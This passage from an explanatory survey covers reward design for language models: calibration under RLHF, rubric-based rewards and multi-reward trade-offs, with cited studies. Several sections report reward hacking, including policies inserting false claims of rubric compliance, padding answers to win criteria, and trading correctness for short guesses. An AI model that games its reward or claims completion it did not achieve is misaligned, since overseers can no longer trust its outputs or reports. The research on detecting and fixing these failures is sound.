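Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models guess more. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had designed to spend longer thinking, declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Yet the later o4-mini declined only 1% on the same test. These models differ in many ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. It suggests that models become less cautious than they should be when the reward depends only on right answers.

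### Confidence that matches the results

A model can also answer and state how sure it is. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, as when it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
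| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

A low error doesn't make the confidence useful. This model got 69 answers right, so it could bring the error down to zero by stating 69% every time, but then a user couldn't tell which answers to check. A second measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 50% means that the confidence doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

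Calibration varied widely among early chatbots. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions from practice materials for the American medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, also from 2023, showed that reinforcement learning had damaged this property. The probabilities that the model gave to the options A, B, C and D matched how often those options were correct well before this training, but less closely afterwards.

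RLHF can worsen calibration because its objective, unlike pretraining's, doesn't favor probabilities that match real frequencies. Pretraining penalizes a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, and that penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the real frequencies. Gans showed that the best policy under RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A 60% and option B 40%, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β = 0.5, the ratio between them grows from 1.5 to about 11, so A gets 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. A sampled answer is right 58% of the time instead of 52%, so accuracy rises as calibration gets worse.

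*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and the one with added supervised training were better calibrated than the version also trained on preferences with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lists this as a problem and argues that it persists because developers generally don't measure calibration.

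Much of the damage can be repaired after training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used pretrained models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. In a Llama model trained with supervised learning and DPO, the calibration error on medical questions fell from 25.2 to 5.4 points. Correcting GPT-4o with a much smaller pretrained model reduced the same error from 21.2 to 7.0 points.

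### Rewards that favour sounding sure

Most users never see a model's internal probabilities, so its stated confidence matters more to them. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models trained with RLHF or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while their supervised predecessors gave a wider range.

To find the cause, the researchers took identical answers and added a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) to one copy and a random low one (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. Hosking and colleagues found a similar weakness in human raters.

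One of Leng and colleagues' two repairs retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on chosen answers, and the reverse on rejected ones. The other removes the confidence rating, scores the answer alone, and then calculates

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the recent average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.4 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 and 1.6 respectively, so confidence now costs reward when the answer is poor.

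The results for Llama 3 8B, where the last row uses this formula, show why one calibration figure isn't enough:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, common sense | Calibration error, common sense | AUC, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.8% | 43.7 | 71.8% | 20.8 | 58.9% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 73.9% | 25.7 | 76.4% | 17.3 | 58.2% |
| RLHF with the formula | 76.4% | 15.5 | 77.0% | 4.6 | 58.4% |

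Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but for this model the calibration error fell in nine of their 12 comparisons. On mathematics it fell because the model got more answers right, not because its stated confidence fell. A model that always gave 100% confidence would have an error of 26.1 points at 73.9% accuracy, almost exactly what they measured. With Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, the error rose slightly in most comparisons.

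The formula lowered the error much further, but the AUC on the common-sense questions hardly changed. The model had become less overconfident without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula may be partly responsible. Because the reward changes linearly with confidence, the highest reward always comes from a rating of 0 or 10, even when the honest rating would be 6.

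The improvement in calibration would not have shown up in an overall rating. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations out of 10, the better-calibrated policy scored 7.87, while the policy from ordinary RLHF scored 8.00.

Newer methods reward a model when its stated confidence matches whether its answer is right, which creates another way to cheat. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration of large language models* (2026) shows that some of these rewards can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, because it can then be sure of being wrong. Suppose the only reward is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model tries to answer correctly and has a 60% chance of being right, its lowest average penalty is 0.24,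 which it gets by stating 60% confidence. It can reduce the penalty to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive to make a deliberate mistake in this example. If p is the chance of being right, an honest attempt then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. That is never less than the 0 points for a deliberate mistake, and it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The paper gives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. It also describes rewards that favour overconfidence or underconfidence, and in its experiments the trained models tended to lean in the direction their reward favoured. Preference training has mostly pushed stated confidence too high, but a developer who scores confidence directly can push it too high or too low.

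## Does scoring against a detailed checklist solve the problem?

Rewards for calibration only work when someone knows the right answer. When a patient asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, there is no answer key. For requests like this, developers increasingly use a rubric of weighted yes/no criteria written for that prompt. A judge model checks the answer against each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into one reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, say rubrics are attractive because people can read why an answer got its score and developers can control which qualities earn a reward.

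Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, and let gₖ be 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Criteria that describe something desirable have positive weights, and criteria that describe a fault have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

reward = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

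Σ₊ sums over the desirable criteria and Σ₋ over the faults, so an answer earns points for each desirable criterion it meets and each listed fault it avoids. The maximum reward is 1.

The four criteria below come from a real training rubric for the car accident question, printed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The two answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
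|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving a single certain diagnosis | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | No | Yes |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common injuries | 7 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 24/34 = 0.71 | 19/34 = 0.56 |

Answer A earns more, although it leaves out the warning signs, which matter most to someone who may be bleeding internally. None of these four criteria checks whether the answer's claims are true. The full rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, so the warning signs are worth only 4% of the full reward.

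### Judges that credit what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards. On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

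Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The measure is conservative because a criterion did not count as rejected if even one panel model credited it.

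The false credit also hurt results outside the training data. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The training judge's scores did not indicate that training should stop. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when the answer at most implied it, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same.

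Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, report an extreme case. Their policy first imitated answers that a stronger model had written while seeing the rubric, and then trained on a rubric reward. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was complete and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave this answer 1.000, although the required derivation was missing. Late in training, 75% of the policy's answers contained such language. When the researchers had the same judge regrade those answers and told it not to credit mere claims of compliance, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could apparently discount such claims when instructed to.

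### A better score for a worse answer

Better judging reduces false credit, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that it doesn't fix. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge with its starting model on 500 prompts. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

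| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Here the panel found that the answers met the criteria more often after training, but the answers still got worse. The panel's three judges agreed on the direction of the change in completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Training with the weak judge did more damage, but in all four runs the panel preferred the starting model when it had no rubric.

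On HealthBench's prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24, probably because the trained model's answers to those prompts were much shorter. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results there to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but that can't explain the smaller fall in these ratings, because the judges didn't see the criteria and the model hadn't trained on them.

The experiment has one training run for each combination of subject and judge, and no people rated overall quality.

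### Why these rubrics reward saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 medical criteria by what they check. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or of some unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric can list the facts a good answer contains but not every way an answer could mislead.

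Suppose an answer doesn't yet meet a presence-based criterion with weight w, and a new sentence has a chance q of meeting it. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward by q × w / Σ|w|. If no criterion checks for errors or padding, the sentence can't lower the reward, so adding it raises the expected reward however small q is. The threshold for adding it is therefore zero, whereas in the earlier captioning example, a model trained on F1 gained by naming an object only if the object had more than a 37.5% chance of being real.

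After training, the model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence-based criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rise in presence-based criteria accounts for almost all of the improvement in its rubric score. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a stock sentence about seeing a doctor is enough to meet many of these criteria.

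These are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't retrain the model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away.

### Are the criteria at fault, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and evaluated it with two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each prompt, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as that an emergency referral should be clear.

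Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was to avoid a referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The researchers also measured the incentive directly by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the training reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording the answer. A policy could therefore omit its key recommendation, name one more checklist item without analyzing it, and still gain about six points.

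Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure. In the car accident rubric, the group for recognizing an emergency is worth 59 of 233 points. An answer that doesn't recommend urgent evaluation loses all 59, whatever else it gets right in that group. The table compares ProRubric with other ways of using the criteria, each averaged over three training runs.

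| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the loss, so how the verdicts are combined matters. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric. For this model, that single score was a better reward than the sum of the verdicts on each item.

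But the last row weakens the claim that the criteria aren't to blame. Adding one criterion, which required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered almost as much as grouping did. That supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that these rubrics leave something out. Some improvement was to be expected, because the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Using the new criterion together with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, still well below the starting model's score.

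ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material can still raise the score. Imitation did better on these measures. The researchers trained the same starting model to copy answers selected for their high rubric scores, and it reached 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric, but it did worse than before on a medical exam. Imitation's better results suggest that the rubric was useful for choosing good answers and became harmful when a policy could search for ways to raise the score.

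The damage also depended on the task. On criteria shared by four subjects, training on the summed score lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing, for reasons the researchers leave open.

### Rewarding only the sentences that help

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the rubric score as a measure of recall and add the missing half, precision. They split an answer into sentences and count the share that are both necessary and factually correct. To decide what is necessary, a judge finds the sentences that help to meet each criterion and divides one unit of credit equally among them. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence is necessary if its credit from all the criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. If P is precision and R is recall, the reward is

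(1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

At β = 1 this is the F1 score, and a larger β gives recall more weight. Suppose that 10 of an answer's 20 sentences are necessary and correct and that the answer meets 40% of its rubric. Its F1 reward is 0.44. If the model adds 20 sentences, of which one is useful, and recall rises to 45%, the ordinary rubric reward goes up from 0.40 to 0.45, but the F1 reward drops to 0.34 because precision has fallen from 10/20 to 11/40.

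Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then scored the answers against the rubric. It also compared them, without the rubric, with the starting model's answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against starting model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
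| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric with heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and recall (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% with the ordinary rubric to 74.1% with the new reward. The paper's abstract instead gives starting points of 10.6% and 22.1%, which come from the best rival method that rewards only coverage.

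The model trained with the ordinary rubric was an unusually weak baseline. In a published example about a cough, it signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", began answering again, and repeated this until it was cut off mid-sentence. A model trained with a reward that penalizes repetition will easily beat it. The win over the starting model is more impressive, since that model didn't repeat itself like this.

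Small fixes to the rubric barely changed precision (third and fourth rows), even though one of the general criteria required every claim to be correct and the other required every part of the answer to be needed. A yes/no criterion about the whole answer gives a policy no reward for removing three of its five errors, whereas the sentence count rewards each removal.

The overall-preference reward won nearly as often as the new reward but had lower recall. Its win rate partly reflects its design, because it was also based on comparisons with the starting model.

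### Do the judges simply prefer short answers?

The judges might have disliked the trained models' answers only because they were long. One reason to suspect this is that Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer with one false claim out of ten gets a 5, while an answer with three out of thirty gets a 3, even though the error rate is the same. In their data, meeting more presence-based criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a higher share of false claims. Correctness scores may therefore have fallen mostly because the answers made more claims, though a patient who reads a longer answer still sees more false ones.

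Several checks count against a simple preference for brevity:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retrained its model with half the length limit. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness only went from 26.0 to 27.1.
- When its researchers capped both models' answers at 2,048 tokens, ProRubric beat the ordinary rubric in 83% of decided comparisons in medicine and 79% in science.
- Answers from the model that Ryu and colleagues trained on precision and recall were 45% longer than the starting model's and less concise by GPT-5.4's own ratings. GPT-5.4 still preferred them 68% of the time.

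Results are more mixed when the judge changes. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the rubric-trained model in dialogue and writing, but in medicine they preferred the starting model, in 66% and 94% of decided comparisons respectively. In science, DeepSeek chose the trained model's fuller answers nearly every time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the starting model's answers in 90% of decided comparisons. Ryu and colleagues tried a second set of judging instructions but left out the models trained only on coverage, so that test can't show whether those models would have done any better.

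The medical results are therefore hard to explain by a preference for short answers, but in all of them the judges were models. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used human judges in a study at Meta, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, and machine learning experts preferred its plans to the starting model's for 70% of research goals.

Their reward had protections that an ordinary rubric lacks. A criterion earned credit only if the relevant part of the plan followed seven general guidelines, which ruled out overlooked flaws, vague proposals and unjustified cost, among other things. The researchers also strictly limited the length of the final plan, because plans had grown much longer in early runs. The experts' preference shows that training on a rubric can produce answers people find better, but it doesn't show which of these protections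 was necessary.

### What the verdicts show and the total hides

Unlike a preference, a rubric records which criteria each answer met, so Mahmoud and colleagues could trace false credit to particular criteria and find that nine-tenths of the weight rewarded the presence of something in the answer. Preferences alone would have shown them that the judges disagreed, but not what they disagreed about.

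A judge's verdicts show which criteria a response meets, but the reward loses that information when a program adds them up. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, recovered it for a chat model by sorting the rubric criteria into five kinds and scoring each kind from the verdicts the judge had already given. While the total reward kept rising, the communication style score stalled and the conciseness score fell steadily. The model was listing irrelevant or redundant points to meet more criteria. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, peaked at 70.8% and averaged 67.4% over the last third of training, still above the starting model's 61.8%.

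Reading the verdicts separately doesn't reveal faults that the criteria miss. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the criteria that asked the judge to verify correctness held 3.6% of the weight, and the model's score on them rose from 36.2% to 39.1%. A developer who split the rubric score by category would have concluded that accuracy had improved slightly, but the judges without a rubric lowered their accuracy rating by 0.85 points.

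## Does training on separate rewards remove the trade-off?

Developers can train a separate reward model for each quality instead of writing a rubric for each prompt. They can then watch every score during training and change how much it counts. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, using questions that call for a paragraph-length answer based on supplied passages.

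### Three reward models instead of one

Crowdworkers marked errors in answers from T5-large, a small language model that had first learned from 1,000 example answers. From these marks, the researchers trained three reward models:

- Relevance gives +1 to each part of a sentence that is free of irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, and −1 to each part that isn't.
- Factuality gives +1 to each sentence that the passages support and −1 to each sentence with a false or unverifiable claim.
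- Completeness gives the whole answer one score, which the model learns from pairs of answers with the usual preference loss.

The policy trains on

0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness − KL penalty

and receives each score right after the text it concerns. In the paper's illustration, an answer about boiling water at high altitude starts with a false sentence and continues with a true one. The false sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for factuality. The true one earns 0.3 and 0.5, and completeness adds another 0.3 at the end. A single preference reward gives the whole answer −0.35, with no sign of which sentence was wrong.

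The same crowdworkers also judged whole answers in pairs, which took them about as long. Wu and colleagues trained a second policy on those preferences for comparison. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of the text without errors.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| One preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
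| Three rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

The preference reward improved factuality and completeness but made answers less relevant. With three rewards, factuality and completeness rose further and relevance held steady. These scores favor the three-reward policy because they come from the same reward models that trained it. But crowdworkers who checked answers to 200 questions also found that it did best on all three qualities. Overall, they preferred its answers on 61 questions and the preference-reward policy's on 49, a gap that could easily be chance.

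Unlike the preference reward, the three rewards are also local, which may explain part of the gain. In another experiment, where the reward covered only toxicity, scoring each sentence as the model wrote it instead of the whole text at the end cut the average toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Separate questions were also easier for reward models to learn. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the preference model.

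### The rewards still compete

Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. The scores from this experiment come from a different set of questions, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Rewards | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
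| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Each quality was worse without its own reward than with all three rewards. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

The competition continued when all three rewards were present. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 training steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Small changes to the relevance weight alone produced quite different models:

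| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 |

None of these models beats another on all three qualities. With a weight of 0.4, completeness is even lower than the supervised model's. The three models have nearly the same ROUGE scores.

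### Choosing the balance after training

Wu and colleagues had to fix the weights before training, so a different balance would need another training run. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation such runs need. Its method extends DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning, to several qualities. It produces one model for each set of weights, and users or developers choose among the finished models.

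Suppose the qualities are helpfulness, with weight w, and harmlessness, with weight 1 − w. For any two answers to a prompt, the method aims for

β × log(change in odds) = w × h + (1 − w) × s

The change in odds is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of the first answer relative to the second. The first answer leads the second by h in helpfulness and s in harmlessness, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the first answer leads by 2 points in helpfulness but trails by 3 in harmlessness, the right-hand side is 1 when w is 0.8 and −1 when w is 0.4. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by about 7.4 in the model with the higher w and divides them by about 7.4 in the other.

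Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings, from all harmlessness to all helpfulness. With simulated feedback, the range of trade-offs was at least as good as that from RLHF with weighted rewards. Each model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for RLHF. All the evaluators were automatic, so the results don't show whether people would notice the same differences.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids training a model for every weighting. It trains one model on each reward and then averages their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

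merged model = λ × model 1 + (1 − λ) × model 2

The value of λ is chosen after training, so two runs can produce any number of mixtures. However, a merged model may not behave like one trained on the mixed reward. When Zhou and colleagues tried a DPO version of merging with simulated feedback, it gave consistently worse trade-offs than their own method.

### Balances that no weights produce

A range of models like this approximates the Pareto frontier, but a weighted sum can miss part of it. Suppose a developer could build any of these three models:

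| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Total if accuracy has weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

All three are on the frontier, because switching from any one to another raises one quality and lowers the other. A reader who needs at least 0.5 on both qualities would choose B, but no choice of weights gives B the highest score. If w is the weight on accuracy, A scores 0.3 + 0.6w and C scores 0.9 − 0.6w, and the larger of these is never below 0.6.

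*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the geometric reason. On a graph with accuracy on one axis and completeness on the other, all outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Raising the total moves the line outward, and the best outcome is the last one it touches. Where the frontier curves inward, the line passes the middle before it passes at least one of the ends, so no set of weights makes the middle the best outcome. If B scored 0.7 on both qualities, the frontier would bulge outward there, and B would have the highest total for any accuracy weight between one third and two thirds. The frontier in the earlier effort-budget example bulges outward everywhere, so each point on it is the best outcome for some set of weights.

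A policy could also answer like A half the time and like C the other half. It would average 0.6 on each quality, which looks better than B, but nobody would receive a balanced answer.

Rewarding the lower of the two scores would select B. Smoother versions of this rule have had mixed results outside language models. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource allocation problems, shows that one of them handles frontiers that curve inward better than a weighted sum does, but still has difficulty when the frontier also has gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that nonlinear rules with good theoretical properties failed in training, partly because the learning signal became too noisy.

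It isn't clear how often the problem matters in practice. In an experiment on reducing bias in small neural networks, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can reach inward-curving stretches of the frontier, and the two methods' frontiers looked similar.

### Sound rewards that do harm together

Adding rewards can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shape of the frontier. In the mathematics experiment by Yuan and colleagues, for instance, equal weights led Qwen3-4B to write answers that were short and tidy but wrong.

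The remedy recalculates the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if it lags behind the average, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 while format and length each average 0.9, and the rewards are alike in the other two respects. The method's default settings then give accuracy a weight of 2.45 and the others 0.27 each. A wrong answer with full marks for format and length now gets about 0.55 points instead of 2, and a correct answer with no marks for either gets 2.45 instead of 1.

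Favouring accuracy from the start worked less well. With a fixed weight of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.75 each on format and length, accuracy averaged 45.9%, below the starting model's 55.9%. Combining the same preference with adaptive weights raised accuracy to 60.2%, but format and length scores were then about 70 instead of 97. A developer who compared the average of the three scores would therefore have picked the less accurate model.

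The result also depends on the learning algorithm. The main experiments used GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. With PPO, which compares each answer with a learned estimate of the expected reward, accuracy under equal weights ended at 54.3%, only slightly below its starting value.

Yuan and colleagues saw a similar conflict in answers with citations. On one set of questions, equal weights raised a Llama model's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7, but its correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. With adaptive weights, the Llama model's correctness rose to 65.3, but Qwen's only went from 22.2 to 23.5. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights improved all three and adaptive weights added less than a point to the average.

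Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe a more basic problem, in which the sum itself favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model can either work a problem out or guess:

| Behaviour | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a short answer | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it out | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |
| Guess | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |

Guessing earns more reward because a guess is sure to be short, while an attempt to solve the problem may be wrong. In this simplified setting, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads the policy to guess, even if it starts out mostly solving problems. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit even when only one is achieved. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training AI agents, describes the same temptation: "looking like a good agent is easier than being a right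 one".

Li and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics problems, awarding 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for an answer under 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems a model solved at least once in four attempts and its average answer length in tokens.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B, solved | Length | Qwen3-4B, solved | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
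| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

The smaller model trained on the sum was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. It wrote only that the answer was 1, but the correct answer is 4. Wanting shorter answers was reasonable, since short correct solutions existed.

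The models trained on the sum of the rewards did about as well as the starting models or better, so most of the damage in this table is missed improvement. In programming, however, when a second reward favoured programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 45.9% to 35.0%, whereas training on correctness alone raised it to 59.3%.

A small weight on brevity doesn't reliably help because of how GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight answers, none of them correct and only one short. The short answer ends up 2.65 standard deviations above the average whether brevity is worth 0.5 points or 0.1. The size of the weight therefore has no effect on problems that the model never solves.

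*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when a reward penalized the length of wrong answers. Training collapsed by step 800 even when this penalty was 30 times weaker than the bonus for short correct answers. Training was stable without the penalty.

The remedy of Li and colleagues likewise makes credit for brevity depend on correctness. If correct and short are each 1 or 0, the reward is

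correct × (1 + short) / 2

A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct one earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. As the last row of the table shows, this made answers 33% to 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone, but lowered the share of problems solved by three to five percentage points. When the reward was instead the lower of the two scores, the rule that would select model B above, Qwen3-4B solved only 21.9% of problems. Under that rule, a long correct answer earns nothing, so the policy isn't rewarded for learning to solve problems before it learns to be brief.

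When it isn't obvious which reward should come first, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and choose the reward that changes the policy least, on the theory that shortcuts involve large changes. This method chose correctness in all their tests, but it can't be a general rule, because it would also choose a reward that no answer earned, since training on that reward would leave the policy unchanged.

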